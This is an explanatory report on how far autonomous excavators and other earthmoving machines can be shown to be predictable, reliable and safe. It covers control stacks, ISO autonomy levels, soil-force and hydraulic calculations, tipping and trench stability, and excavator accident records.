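# Autonomous earthmoving machines: the evidence that they are predictable, reliable and safe

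## Autonomous earthmoving machines and what trusting them means

Earthmoving machines dig, move or compact ground. They include excavators, bulldozers, wheel loaders, graders, rollers and dump trucks. Until recently, nearly all of them had a trained operator in the cab who watched the ground, worked the controls and stopped when somebody walked too close. In autonomous mode, a machine does its task and handles safety without an operator controlling it.

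*AES* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2020), a paper on an autonomous excavator from the Chinese company Baidu, traces the research back to the 1990s, when an experimental loading system could recognise one model of truck and dig one uniform soil. Driverless haul trucks have worked in mines for more than a decade, according to Power & Motion's *The 5 Levels of Autonomy in Off-Highway Equipment*. Excavators took longer, but by August 2026 some were working with empty cabs on active construction sites in the United States, according to Construction Dive's *Bedrock Robotics deploys fully autonomous excavators on jobsites* (2026). Bedrock, the San Francisco company that equips them, had first tested its system for a year under human supervision.

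A standard excavator weighs between 7 and 45 tons, and its arm and upper body can swing around while its tracks stay still. Anyone who lets one work near people on foot, with nobody at the controls, needs good reasons to expect it to operate safely. Judging those reasons takes some knowledge of how the machine works.

### One truck load, step by step

Loading a truck takes four movements: scoop, swing to the truck, dump, and swing back. The Baidu team timed this cycle and found that a human operator averaged 23.6 seconds and the autonomous excavator 25.0. The autonomous excavator was slower because its swing to the truck with a full bucket took 8.5 seconds, against 6.2 for the human. It also carried more, filling the bucket to 105% of its capacity, while the human filled it to 86%.

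During those 25 seconds, the machine is controlled by a chain of programs that engineers call the control stack. Each program uses the output of the one before it, so an error near the start carries through to the movement of the bucket.

An autonomous excavator first has to track the position of its own arm and bucket. Most carry sensors that measure how far each hydraulic cylinder has extended or how steeply each part of the arm tilts. From these readings and the known lengths of the boom (the thick inner arm), the stick (the outer arm) and the bucket, the computer calculates where the bucket's teeth are. *Joint-State Inference for Autonomous Excavators Using Cab-View Vision-Control Fusion* (*Joint-State Inference*, 2026) proposes reading the arm's position from a camera in the cab, so owners would not need the extra sensors. But the bucket goes partly or wholly out of the camera's view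 during digging and loading, when its position matters most.

Next, the machine must determine its position on the site. The 12-ton walking excavator in *Towards Autonomous Excavation Planning* (2023) has a satellite receiver and a motion sensor on its cabin. The receiver uses RTK, a correction signal from a nearby fixed station that reduces satellite positioning error from metres to centimetres.

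The machine also has to measure the shape of the ground. A lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, scans the surroundings, and software turns the measurements into an elevation map, a grid viewed from above in which each cell holds a height. Cameras can also be used. In *ExcavaTwin*, Deng, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a map from images alone that refreshed about every 1.4 seconds. Where the ground had just changed, the map's heights were wrong by 12.74 cm on average, which is probably tolerable for a stockpile but far too much for the floor of a pipe trench.

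With a map in hand, the software picks a spot to dig. Zhao, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *From Target Selection to Digging*, publish the rule that their scaled-down hydraulic excavator follows. It discards cells that are too steep, too flat or too thinly covered with soil, and gives every remaining 10 cm cell a score from normalised measurements:

score = 0.35 × soil thickness + 0.25 × confidence in the data + 0.20 × distance from the pile's edge + 0.10 × preference for middling height − 0.10 × roughness

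Lidar readings fluctuate, so the highest-scoring cell in one scan may score below its neighbour in the next even though nothing has moved. The software therefore keeps its current target until another cell scores 0.10 higher and maintains that lead over three scans.

A planner turns the chosen spot into a series of waypoints for the tip of the bucket, and two learned controllers then control the machine. One, trained by trial and error in simulation, follows the waypoints to the pile and later carries the load to the truck. The other, trained on 104 recordings of a person operating the machine remotely, does the digging. It uses a camera image and the joint positions to predict the next 20 joystick commands, carries out ten of them, and then starts again from a new image.

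In *Towards Learning Boulder Excavation with Hydraulic Excavators* (2025), a learned controller on a 12-ton excavator commands joint speeds six times a second, and a conventional controller converts them into electric currents for the solenoids that open the hydraulic valves. The valves are awkward to command because each has a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce hardly any motion, and its width can differ by direction. The scaled excavator's boom cylinder also had a different top speed in each direction, 35.1 mm per second one way and 18.5 mm per second the other.

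A fixed program empties the bucket, the lidar scans the altered pile, and the cycle repeats. The scaled excavator completed three runs of five scoops without human help while standing still on one type of soil.

Some newer machines have no visible boundaries between these steps. Bedrock uses a model trained end to end, from perception to motion, as Oitzman reports in *Bedrock Robotics’ first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (2026). When testing a machine with a separate map, target and path, an engineer can inspect each one, but a single model may offer little to inspect except the movement itself.

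### Why a building site is harder than a factory or a mapped road

A factory owner can specify everything around a robot arm. TRL's *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomous Capability Framework*, which the British transport research organisation wrote for National Highways, points out that nobody can do this for a construction site or a road. But a road mostly stays the same, so a driverless car can carry a map of it, while an excavator makes any map of its site out of date each time it digs.

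The map also covers only the surface of a pile, because that is all lidar and cameras can measure. The density and hardness of the material inside determine how the bucket will move through it, and sometimes the machine can find out what is inside only by touching it. The Baidu excavator, for example, stops its arm if the bucket strikes something it cannot penetrate. Rain, dust and changing light degrade the sensors, and puddles form where the soil was firm.

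Other people on the site also change the conditions the machine works in. Trucks park in a slightly different place each time, so the excavator has to locate the truck bed again for each load. A haul road may be dug up for a trench a week later. Pipe layers, surveyors and concrete crews need the same ground, often at the same time, and few of them plan their work around what the machine's sensors can detect.

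The Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM), a North American trade group, argues in *Guidance Document Clears Up Ambiguity Around Non-Road Equipment Autonomy* that work sites have boundaries and restricted access, and so carry a different risk from roads with unrestricted traffic. A fence does keep out most people who know nothing about the machines, so this argument seems right, though incomplete. Peter Bleday, head of autonomy at the hydraulics maker Danfoss, told Power & Motion that off-road conditions are better known in advance and that machines move more slowly. But his examples come from farming, where fields resemble one another and the harvest comes on schedule, and they apply poorly to an earthmoving site that changes daily. Low travel speed is also little reassurance near an excavator, which can injure someone without travelling.

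The difficulty of automation also depends on the machine. A roller has a narrow job, and TRL judges it relatively easy to automate. An excavator digs trenches, loads trucks, lifts pipes and shapes slopes, so TRL expects manufacturers to automate it one task at a time. A claim that an excavator is autonomous therefore means little unless it specifies the job and the conditions.

### The vocabulary of ISO 7334

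In March 2025 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published *Earth-moving machinery* (2025), a common vocabulary usually known by its number, ISO 7334. It sets no requirements; those are in other standards, such as ISO 17757, which covers the safety of autonomous machine systems.

ISO divides a machine's work into functions, tasks and use cases. A *function* is the control of movement about or along one axis, such as raising the boom or curling the bucket. A *task* combines functions into intended work, such as digging a trench. A *use case* is a collection of tasks within a given industry and set of conditions. ISO assigns a level of automation to each use case, so the same excavator can have a high level when loading trucks and a low one when lifting pipe.

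Three terms describe these conditions. The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions the manufacturer designed the machine for, the *target operational domain* is the set it can expect to meet on a particular site, and the *current operational domain* is the conditions around it at a given moment. For example, a roller may be designed for dry ground and slopes below ten degrees. A site with gentler slopes appears to be a good match, but after a night of rain the current conditions fall outside the design, and the maker's evidence from dry ground no longer covers the machine.

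When something goes wrong, a person or the system must perform the *fallback*, the action that brings the machine to a *minimum risk condition*, a state in which the remaining risk is acceptable. Stopping immediately is often the wrong way to reach that state. ISO gives the example of a haul truck that has a system failure at speed and leaves the active haul road before stopping, because a stationary truck in the traffic lane is a hazard. An excavator that stops with a full bucket above a truck's cab may also be a hazard.

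Fallback also distinguishes operators from supervisors. An *operator* performs all or part of the work and the fallback, and ISO counts anyone able to bring the machine to the minimum risk condition as an operator. A *supervisor* oversees an autonomous system without performing the fallback. An employee who must press a stop button when the machine fails to detect a pedestrian is therefore an operator, whatever their job title and even if they work in a distant office. An employee who takes a call after the machine has made itself safe is a supervisor.

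ISO assigns its levels according to which of the two, operator or automated system, performs the work and the fallback. For a practical picture of such a scale, AEM's *Levels of Autonomy for Non-Road Equipment* (2025) gives construction examples:

| Level | Name | The person's part | The machine's part | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Manual operation | Does everything | Mechanical tool | Basic excavator |
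| 1 | Assisted operation | Runs most functions; solely responsible for safety | Runs some functions | 2D or 3D machine guidance |
| 2 | Partial automation | Runs fewer than half the functions; still solely responsible | Runs most functions | Grade control with automatic steering |
| 3 | Conditional automation | Actively supervises, starts and finishes the task; responsible for safety | Runs specific functions; warns of obstacles | Remote excavator operation |
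| 4 | Supervised autonomy | Supervises passively; helps when needed | Runs the task; stops for obstacles and alerts the person | Autonomous soil compaction |
| 5 | Unsupervised autonomy | Need not supervise | Runs the task and handles changing conditions | Autonomous haul truck |

The two documents do not match exactly. AEM uses "operator" even for a person who passively watches a level 4 machine. ISO would call that person a supervisor if they had no part in the fallback. AEM's level 3 example is also odd, because a person can drive an excavator by remote control when it has no automation.

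ISO holds the operator ultimately responsible for safe operation at levels 1 to 3, even when the machine has a feature meant to reduce a hazard. If a level 2 excavator that brakes automatically for people fails to brake, the operator should have been watching. Bleday describes the level 3 operator as "the final arbiter of safety". Safety evidence at these levels is therefore about the person and the machine together. Above level 3 the operator is no longer the fallback, so the evidence has to come from the machine's own record.

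A high level of automation does not mean that a machine works well, however. TRL compares a driverless airport shuttle on a single route with a driverless taxi that can go anywhere within a city district. Both can count as level 4, though the taxi's job is far harder. TRL's own framework grades observing, understanding, deciding and acting separately, which makes it easier to spot a machine that moves well but detects poorly.

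### Predictable, reliable, trustworthy

People use these words loosely about machines, and each needs a meaning that somebody could test.

A machine is *predictable* if people nearby can foresee its next movement and if similar inputs produce similar behaviour. Researchers can measure foresight by asking ground crew, the workers on foot who know the machine's hazards, which way it will move next and counting the correct answers. They can measure consistency by repeating a situation and recording how much the results vary. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues ran a version of the consistency test on the rule their scaled excavator uses to choose where to dig. They recorded six sequences of undisturbed piles, each about 26 seconds long, and counted how often the chosen digging spot jumped more than 10 cm from one scan to the next. Because the piles had not changed, the ideal count was zero. The rule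 that keeps its current target produced fewer jumps than rules without memory.

Consistency is hard to achieve on a building site. A neural network with fixed settings will usually return the same output for exactly the same input, but the inputs on a building site are never exactly the same twice. ISO uses the term *indeterminate control system* for one that produces uncertain outputs as its inputs vary. Consistency alone also doesn't make a machine predictable, since one that repeats its movements to the centimetre may still startle people who don't know its routine.

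A machine is *reliable* if its rate of failures and interventions under stated conditions is known and low enough for the job. An intervention is any occasion on which a person has to take over, correct or restart the machine. Bleday describes a level 4 machine as one that does its job 95 to 97% of the time and otherwise stops and asks for help, which leaves 18 to 30 minutes of a ten-hour shift when it isn't doing its job. The Baidu team reported 24 hours per intervention, based on continuous operation at an indoor waste plant. If that figure rests on one uninterrupted day, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one intervention every eight hours. If interventions arrive at random at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in 24 hours is e^(−24λ), which drops to 5% only when λ reaches about one in eight.

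A reliable machine can still be unsafe. An excavator could load trucks for a month without help even though its cameras miss anyone who crouches. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, a limit that can cause harm even when nothing is broken. A machine can also be safe but unreliable, for example if it stops for a shadow every ten minutes.

*Trustworthy* is the hardest of the three words, and ISO 7334 does not define it. Trust is an attitude, and people can trust a dangerous machine or distrust a sound one. Here, a machine is trustworthy when evidence justifies trusting it for a stated use in a stated place. Checking this means writing down the claim, including its figure and conditions, then asking whether the tests covered those conditions and were numerous enough to support the figure. An untested excavator might be superb, but anyone who relied on it would be relying on luck.

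Different claims call for different kinds of evidence, and even one question, such as whether an excavator will stop before its swinging rear end hits a worker crouching behind it, can require several. Physics can give the stopping angle for a known speed and load. A hazard analysis may first identify the danger to the crouching worker, though it cannot give the frequency of the event. Failure-rate calculations cover a broken sensor or a stuck valve, but not an intact detector that fails to recognise the posture. Simulation can cover ten thousand artificial cases, far more than the more realistic tests with dummies in real mud. Field trials show how the whole machine behaves on real ground, usually for a short time. Operating records show what actually happened, but serious accidents are rare enough that a year without one on a few machines may prove little. Studies of people can address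 whether the worker could have foreseen the swing. A certificate shows that somebody checked the machine against a standard, which helps to the extent that the standard accounts for crouching workers.

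## How far soil and hydraulics can be predicted by calculation

An engineer can calculate a digging force, a positioning error or a tipping load before any machine moves, so calculation is the easiest evidence to obtain. The formulas are old and mostly sound, but their inputs are much less certain, especially the strength of the ground.

### The wedge model of digging force

When a bucket or blade pushes through soil, a wedge of soil breaks loose in front and slides up the steel. The standard model treats this wedge as a solid block on the point of slipping. A. R. Reece published it in 1964 as the fundamental equation of earthmoving, and E. McKyes developed it in a textbook. *Deriving The Fundamental Equation of Earthmoving and Configuring Vortex Studio Earthmoving Simulation* (Wagner, 2025) derives it step by step.

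The model starts from the soil's shear strength, τ = c + σ tan φ. The cohesion c is the strength soil has under no pressure, σ is the pressure across the shearing surface, and the angle of internal friction φ sets how much strength that pressure adds. Dry sand has almost no cohesion, and saturated clay has almost no friction when a bucket cuts it quickly.

Five forces act on the wedge: the push of the blade, the wedge's own weight, the weight of loose soil heaped on top, the cohesion along the surface where the wedge is breaking free, and the reaction of the ground underneath. If the wedge is not accelerating, these balance both horizontally and vertically. Combining the two balances eliminates the ground reaction and leaves the force on the blade:

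F = w × (γd²Nγ + cdNc + QNQ)

The first term comes from the soil's weight, the second from its cohesion and the third from the heap, or surcharge. On level ground, the three N factors depend only on angles:

Nγ = (cot ρ + cot β) × sin(φ + β) / (2 sin(δ + ρ + φ + β))

Nc = cos φ / (sin β × sin(δ + ρ + φ + β))

NQ = sin(φ + β) / sin(δ + ρ + φ + β)

Wagner's version has a fourth term for soil that sticks to the steel, which the example below leaves out.

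Engineers cannot see β, the angle at which the wedge shears off, so they try different values and keep the one that makes Nγ smallest. This follows McKyes's reasoning that soil fails along the path of least resistance.

### The same cut in dry sand and in stiff clay

The table defines each symbol and gives values for a cut one metre wide and 0.3 m deep, just as the bucket starts to move, before any heap has formed.

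| Symbol | Meaning | Dry sand | Stiff clay |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Width of the cut | 1 m | 1 m |
| d | Depth of the cut | 0.3 m | 0.3 m |
| ρ | Angle between blade and ground surface | 60° | 60° |
| γ | Weight of the soil per cubic metre | 16 kN | 19 kN |
| φ | Angle of internal friction | 35° | 0° |
| δ | Friction angle between soil and steel | 23° | 0° |
| c | Cohesion | 0 | 50 kPa |
| Q | Weight of heaped soil per metre of width | 0 | 0 |
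| β | Angle at which the soil shears | 26.5° | 60° |
| F | Force on the blade | 2.8 kN | 21 kN |

In the sand, Nγ is 1.95 and the force is 16 × 0.3² × 1.95, or 2.8 kN. In the clay, Nγ is the same at every β, so the example uses the angle that minimises the cohesion term. At that angle Nc is 1.33 and the cohesion term is 50 × 0.3 × 1.33, or 20 kN. The clay's weight adds 1 kN, so the total force is about seven and a half times that in the sand. *In Situ Soil Property Estimation for Autonomous Earthmoving Using Physics-Infused Neural Networks* (Wagner, Soylemezoglu and colleagues, 2023) uses ranges for its model that include the sand's friction angle and both soil weights. The clay's cohesion is a textbook value, five times the top of the paper's range.

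Suppose an engineer tunes a controller in the sand and sets it to raise the bucket whenever resistance passes 5 kN. In the clay, the bucket reaches that limit at a depth of 7 cm, so it scrapes off a thin layer and goes to the truck nearly empty. If the engineer instead tunes the controller in the clay and sets the limit at 25 kN, the bucket doesn't meet that much resistance in the sand until it is 0.9 m down, and it can dig through the planned trench floor unless something else limits its depth.

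A controller that follows a fixed path can stall the machine, because the path may demand more force than the machine has. In *In-Situ Soil-Property Estimation and Bayesian Mapping with a Simulated Compact Track Loader*, Wagner, Soylemezoglu and Driggs-Campbell (2025) point out that assuming strong soil everywhere avoids stalling but wastes time in weak soil. Heavy hydraulics respond slowly, and Wagner and colleagues warn that strong corrections can make the tool oscillate dangerously.

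The equation is also sensitive to its inputs. If the sand's friction angle is 40° instead of 35°, and its friction against steel changes in proportion, the calculated force rises from 2.8 to 3.7 kN, while at 30° it falls to 2.2 kN. Doubling the depth quadruples the force in sand but only about doubles it in clay, because the weight term grows with the square of depth and the cohesion term grows in proportion to depth. Once 0.2 m³ of sand has piled up in front of the bucket, the surcharge term adds nearly 5 kN, more than the force of the cut itself.

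The surcharge term may be the weakest part of the model. Wagner describes a study in which researchers predicted the force on a tool in artificial lunar soil to within 20 to 30% of the measured value. They cut the surcharge term to a tenth and chose the shearing angle by another rule to make the equation fit their data. An unadjusted prediction for an unfamiliar soil would probably be less accurate.

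The equation also gives no usable answer when δ, ρ, φ and β add up to 180° or more, as they can with a steep blade in high-friction soil, because the forces no longer balance. Makers of simulators that use the equation to train machines have to substitute another rule in these cases. The equation assumes a flat blade and uniform soil, so it doesn't cover a dry crust over soft silt or a band of gravel halfway down.

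An engineer can use calculation to set bounds on a machine's behavior. Calculating the digging force for the strongest soil consistent with a ground survey shows whether the machine might stall, and calculating it for the weakest shows how deep the bucket might plunge.

### What the hydraulics add

How the bucket moves depends on the hydraulics as well as on the force the cut needs. The computer sends a current to a small pilot valve, which shifts a larger main valve, which lets oil into a cylinder. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) reports that on a Bobcat mini-excavator, the two valve stages contribute to delay, and the shared oil supply makes the cylinders affect one another.

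*A Data-Driven Modeling and Motion Control of Heavy-Load Hydraulic Manipulators* (2024) models the valves' dead zone with a simple formula. The valve's output is zero when the command is between a left edge Dl and a right edge Dr. Above Dr, the output is the command minus Dr, and below Dl it is the command minus Dl. If the edges were fixed, software could cancel the effect by adding Dr or Dl to the command. But valves also show hysteresis, meaning that the response depends on whether the command is rising or falling, and *First Lessons Learned of an Artificial Intelligence Robotic System* (2025) lists varying dead zones among the difficulties of automating excavators and cranes.

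*Task Space Control of Hydraulic Construction Machines using Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Brell-Cokcan, 2023) reports measurements of some of these effects on a Brokk 170, a remote-controlled demolition machine with an excavator-like arm. Its dead zone covered roughly 7% of the command range. A joint took about 400 milliseconds to respond from rest but only 100 if it was already moving. Given equally strong commands in opposite directions, the joint reached about 27° per second with gravity and 14° against it. If a controller is designed for the shorter delay but the longer one occurs, a joint moving at 14° per second could end up about 4° from its predicted position.

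The pump is another source of error. On the 22-ton excavator in *Data-Driven Multi-step Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Industrial Heavy Load Hydraulic Robot* (2024), one pump supplies three actuators. When they need more oil than it can deliver, at least one slows down, so the same boom command can produce different speeds depending on how the stick is moving. Lee and Brell-Cokcan found hardly any such effect, but they had capped the valve signal at about 65% of its maximum, so the pump may never have run short.

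Temperature matters because oil thins as it warms. A common grade of hydraulic oil is about ten times thicker near freezing than at 40 °C, so a machine may respond differently on a winter morning than it does that afternoon. A laboratory can avoid this problem, and the hydraulic rig in *Construction of an Impedance Control Test Bench* (2025) has a chiller that helps hold its oil at 40 °C. Wear changes the response more slowly, as oil leaks past ageing seals and valve parts. Dirt can change it suddenly, as when the pilot stages of the first servo valves clogged on *HEAP* (2021), a walking excavator converted for autonomous work.

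Engineers have largely stopped trying to calculate soil and hydraulic behaviour from first principles. *Heavy Metal Acrobatics* (2026), which describes a skid-steer loader that learned to balance, calls hydraulic delays and non-linearities "very laborious to model" and specific to each machine. The team instead recorded the loader's behaviour and trained a neural network to predict it.

*Precision at Speed* (Canales, Nan and colleagues, 2026) had a neural network learn the hydraulics of an 11.5-ton excavator with no prior model. The excavator first moved its joints with random wave-like commands, then repeatedly planned movements, carried them out and retrained the network on the results. It did not measure hydraulic pressure, so the network used a short history of joint positions, speeds and commands to account for delayed effects. After 40 minutes, the bucket followed paths at high speed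 with an average error below one centimetre.

That is much better than a site usually needs, and it suggests that hydraulic error is fairly manageable while a machine stays in the condition it was in when it learned. But the test involved following paths without the resistance of soil. Canales and colleagues also note that machines of the same class can respond differently, so a result from one excavator is only weak evidence about another.

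### From joint angle to bucket tip

Even with perfect hydraulics, the bucket goes to the wrong place if the computer has the wrong joint angles. The error at the tip is roughly the distance from the joint to the tip multiplied by the angular error in radians. At a reach of 9 m, an error of half a degree (0.0087 radians) puts the bucket about 8 cm off.

Errors in the joint angles can add up. The 30-ton excavator in *IL-ACT* (2026) has a 6.2 m boom, a 3.1 m stick and a 1.9 m bucket. With the arm straight, an error of half a degree at the boom joint moves the tip by 9.8 cm. The same error moves it by 4.4 cm at the stick joint and 1.7 cm at the bucket joint. If all three errors are in the same direction, the tip is 16 cm off. If they are independent, about 11 cm is more typical. Digging a trench floor to within a few centimetres at full reach therefore requires joint angles accurate to roughly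 a tenth of a degree.

Inclinometers, which measure tilt against gravity, reduce the error in the calculated bucket position. *Learning a System-Level Surrogate for Hydraulic Excavators* (2026) describes a commercial excavator with one at each joint. If each sensor measures its own link's tilt directly, an error in the boom angle doesn't carry through to the stick and bucket, and the worst-case position error from half-degree sensor errors falls from 16 to about 10 cm. However, digging produces a lot of acceleration and vibration, which disturb these sensors.

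*Joint-State Inference for Autonomous Excavators Using Cab-View Vision-Control Fusion* describes a method that estimates an excavator's joint angles from the current cab-camera image and the last ten joystick commands. For the bucket, which is often hidden, it also uses its own last ten estimates of all the joints. The team recorded 50 simulated digging runs, trained the network on 40 and tested it on five it had not seen. The average error was 0.02° for the boom, 0.13° for the stick, 0.69° for swing and 0.97° for the bucket. The largest bucket error was 7.1°.

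Swing errors move the bucket tip further than bucket errors do, although the researchers concentrate on the bucket, where the average error in degrees is larger. On a machine the size of the one in *IL-ACT*, an average swing error of 0.69° moves the tip 11 cm sideways at a 9 m reach, while an average bucket error of 0.97° moves it about 3 cm. The worst swing error, 2.8°, would move it 44 cm, which could put the bucket into the side of a truck or through the wall of a trench.

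The team also let a controller dig in simulation with the estimated angles. It completed 19 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 with the true angles, and moved slightly less soil. One failure in 20 runs is too few to show that the estimates made the controller less reliable. The success criterion was also lenient, since a run counted if the machine completed the digging procedure and collected more than 600 kg, regardless of exactly where the bucket cut. Nobody has yet tried the method on a real excavator, where mud on the lens and vibration would add errors.

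### Tipping and the edge of a trench

An excavator tips when the load's turning effect about the edge of the tracks exceeds the machine's own. If the machine weighs G and its centre of gravity is a distance a inside that edge, and the load weighs L and hangs a distance b beyond it, the machine tips when L × b exceeds G × a.

Suppose a 20-tonne excavator, with its centre of gravity 1.2 m inside the track edge, holds 2 tonnes of bucket and soil 7 m beyond that edge. On level ground, the machine's weight produces a moment of 235 kN·m resisting tipping and the load produces an opposing moment of 137 kN·m, a safety margin of 1.7. If the ground slopes 10° towards the load, with the machine's centre of gravity 1 m above the ground and the load 2 m up, the moments become 198 and 142 kN·m, and the margin drops to 1.4. If the arm is also lowering the load and brakes at half the acceleration of gravity,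 the load's effective weight briefly rises by half. Its moment reaches 213 kN·m, exceeding the machine's 198, and the far track begins to lift.

A machine that is safe while holding still can be unsafe while stopping, which matters for any system that responds to trouble by stopping quickly. Lee and Brell-Cokcan capped their machine's valve signal partly because sudden movement of several joints might overturn it. *HEAP* describes another danger on a walking excavator with air-filled tyres, where arm movements can come close to the machine's natural rocking frequency. That excavator can damp the rocking with its actively controlled legs, which ordinary machines don't have.

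If the teeth hook under a slab, L becomes the force the cylinders can exert instead of the weight of a bucketful. The computer can estimate that force from cylinder pressure and can measure tilt and arm position, so tipping on firm ground is one of the more predictable hazards. On soft ground, the track may sink, and the tilt then grows as the load shifts outwards.

The same uncertainty about the ground is much worse at the edge of a trench. Soil slips along a plane when its weight pulls harder than its strength can hold. Wagner, Soylemezoglu and Driggs-Campbell use a safety factor for this when calculating how loose soil slides in their terrain map, and the same expression works for a trench wall:

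safety factor = (cL + W cos α tan φ) / (W sin α)

Here α is the slope of the slip plane, L is its length, W is the weight resting on it, and c and φ are the soil's cohesion and friction angle. The soil slips when the factor falls below 1.

For a vertical trench wall 2 m high in the stiff clay of the earlier example, the weakest plane has a factor of safety of 5.3. Parking the 20-tonne excavator beside the trench, with half its weight on a 4 m track near the edge, lowers the factor to 2.9, which is still a comfortable margin. If rain or earlier digging has reduced the cohesion from 50 to 15 kPa, the wall has a factor of 1.6 without the excavator and stands unsupported. With the excavator beside it, the factor is 0.86 and the wall collapses.

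Two sites can have the same trench and machine, and probably the same lidar map, but differ in soil cohesion, which varies with moisture and compaction. Time also matters, because a clay wall may stand for hours after digging and then fail as the water pressure inside it changes. For a machine working alone near an edge, the sensible calculation uses the weakest soil the site could plausibly contain, even if that keeps the tracks farther back than an experienced operator would choose.

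### Measuring the ground by digging it

A machine could do better than a pessimistic guess if it measured the soil as it worked. In principle, its computer could use the wedge equation to work out the soil's properties from the force and the shape of the cut. But Wagner and colleagues found in 2023 that many combinations of cohesion and friction produce the same force.

In one study, a neural network trained on a simulated blade received one second of positions, speeds and commands, estimated the soil properties and used them in the wedge equation to predict the force. When the simulator used only the wedge equation, the average force error was 11%. When it used its full soil physics, with loose particles and various corrections, the error was still only 13%, even though most of the estimated soil properties no longer matched the simulator's own values.

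Wagner and colleagues extended the method in 2025 to a simulated compact track loader, a small machine on rubber tracks with a bulldozer blade. They recorded 268 ten-second episodes in clay, loam, sand and gravel, at densities from very loose to fully packed, over uneven ground. The new network also estimates the uncertainty of each soil property, which makes it possible to build a soil map by Bayesian updating. Each cell of the map holds an estimate and its uncertainty, and each new pass combines the old estimate with the new one, giving more weight to the more certain of the two. For example, if a cell has a cohesion of 20 kPa, give or take 10, and a new pass gives 40, give or take 5, the updated value is 36, give or take 4.5.

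In one trial, a person drove the loader across loose clay that contained a strip of dense clay. The map of expected cutting forces showed mostly higher values inside the strip, but also some false high readings, often where a push began. In other attempts, the blade's pitch differed slightly from anything in the training data, and the soil estimates were poor.

The evidence is still thin, because the soil estimates were tested in a simulator and on the same dataset used for training. The estimates were good for friction but poor for soil weight. Cohesion was consistently too high, perhaps because loose particles in the simulator added force that the network attributed to the soil. This may not matter much for planning a cut, because the predicted force is still about right. It matters a great deal at a trench edge, where overestimating cohesion makes a weak wall look safe. If repeated passes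 all erred in the same direction, they would reduce the uncertainty without correcting the error.

Artan, Magnusson and Marshall (2026), in *Digging for Data*, estimated the size of broken rock from the vibrations it caused as it struck a loader's bucket. Two operators made 225 digs in five piles at a Swedish quarry, using a battery-electric loader with an 18-tonne capacity. Motion sensors on the bucket and boom recorded the vibrations, and software compared each pile's signal with that of a reference pile.

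Sieving showed that the finest pile had an average rock size 0.39 times that of the reference, and the coarsest of the four crushed-rock piles 2.55 times. The vibration method, using the second of two bucket sensors, gave 0.38 and 1.86 with the more experienced operator and 0.38 and 2.70 with the other. A commercial camera tool, working from photographs of the piles, gave 0.75 and 2.05. The vibration method was closer to the sieve result than the camera on fine rock, but its results on coarse rock varied with the operator. An autonomous loader that digs the same way each time might reduce that variation, though Artan and colleagues have not yet tested one. Their sieve figures are also approximate, because each comes from a single sample. For the coarsest crushed rock, the laboratory found that 66% of the sample by weight passed a 90 mm sieve and 82% a 125 mm one. The team calculated that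 if those shares had been 80% and 90%, and the 180 mm reading were left out, the average size would have been 72 mm instead of 84 mm.

The force in the lift cylinders was not useful in practice. Artan and colleagues suspect this is because the operators' constant use of the cylinders damped the vibrations. The method also gives only a size relative to a known pile, and so far it has worked in one quarry with one type of rock.

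All of these methods rely on contact with the ground, so none can detect a boulder or a pipe before the bucket reaches it. In the sand example, an object that resists with 10 kN would stand out against the usual digging force of 2.8 kN. In the clay, the bucket already pushes with 21 kN, and it may well break a plastic water pipe without any change in force that the computer could distinguish from a harder lump of clay. The machine needs the pipe's position from drawings or a survey before it starts to dig, and drawings of buried pipes are often inaccurate.

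## Hazard analysis of autonomous machines and their sites

Engineers use hazard analysis to search systematically for ways a system could cause harm before an accident happens. They must identify what a machine has to stop for before they can calculate its stopping distance. The natural starting point is the accidents that excavators already cause with drivers in their cabs.

### How excavators kill people

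According to *Excavators*, by Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), most fatal and serious excavator injuries happen in one of three ways. The excavator travels into somebody, often while reversing. It slews (rotates its upper body) and traps somebody against a wall or a vehicle. Or its bucket hits somebody, because the arm is moving or the bucket has fallen off. Most of the people who die are working near the machine, not driving it.

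In 2024 an excavator was moving backwards to fill a trench on a rural site in Queensland when its track struck a worker, according to initial enquiries reported in WorkSafe Queensland's *Fatality*. In 2023 a crew in the United States was using an excavator to help unload a fuel tank from a trailer when the bucket suddenly moved and killed a truck driver, according to the *June 9, 2023 Fatality* report from MSHA, the mine safety regulator. In July 2025 Equipment World reported that excavator buckets had killed three American workers in two months, all of them while working in an excavation.

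Dropped buckets often involve a quick coupler, a device that lets the driver change attachments without leaving the cab. An empty bucket can weigh 900 pounds (about 400 kg), according to CDC's *Preventing Struck-by Fatalities Related to Excavator Quick Couplers, Buckets, and Attachments*.

National statistics give only a rough idea of the scale. In Great Britain, 25 construction workers died in accidents in the year to March 2026, compared with a five-year average of 37, according to HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026). Falls from height account for 19 of that average, which leaves about 18 deaths a year from all other causes, including excavators. In the United States, vehicles and mobile equipment killed 65 construction workers on foot in 2023, down from 87 in 2012, according to Roads & Bridges' *Transportation incidents remain leading cause of construction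 worker fatalities* (2026). The US figures include deaths caused by cars and road trucks.

NIOSH, the American research institute for workplace safety, linked 346 deaths to excavators and backhoe loaders between 1992 and 2000, or about 38 a year. *Development of Unmanned Excavator Vehicle System for Performing Dangerous Construction Work* reports that excavators caused 121 of the 632 deaths from machinery on Korean building sites between 2009 and 2015, more than any other machine. None of these figures is a rate per hour of machine work, which is needed to compare a staffed excavator with an autonomous one.

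HSE recommends five precautions for excavators: barriers that keep people out, more than half a metre of clearance around the machine, a good view from the driver's seat, a marshaller who directs movements, and a properly secured bucket. Barriers, clearance and a secure bucket work the same way whoever controls the excavator. The view from the seat and the marshaller rely on a driver who can see and take directions, so an autonomous machine needs substitutes for both.

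Accident records from before automation can't include hazards that automation introduces, such as a truck restarting while a mechanic walks up to it.

### From a loss to a requirement

ISO 12100 is the general standard for assessing the risks of machinery. The designer first sets the machine's limits, including its intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer then identifies the hazards, estimates the risk of each from the severity and likelihood of harm, and decides whether that risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the designer removes the hazard or reduces the risk, then repeats the assessment. For the swinging rear of an excavator, that could mean choosing a model whose rear barely projects beyond its tracks, then fencing off the swing area, and using warning signs only for the remaining risk.

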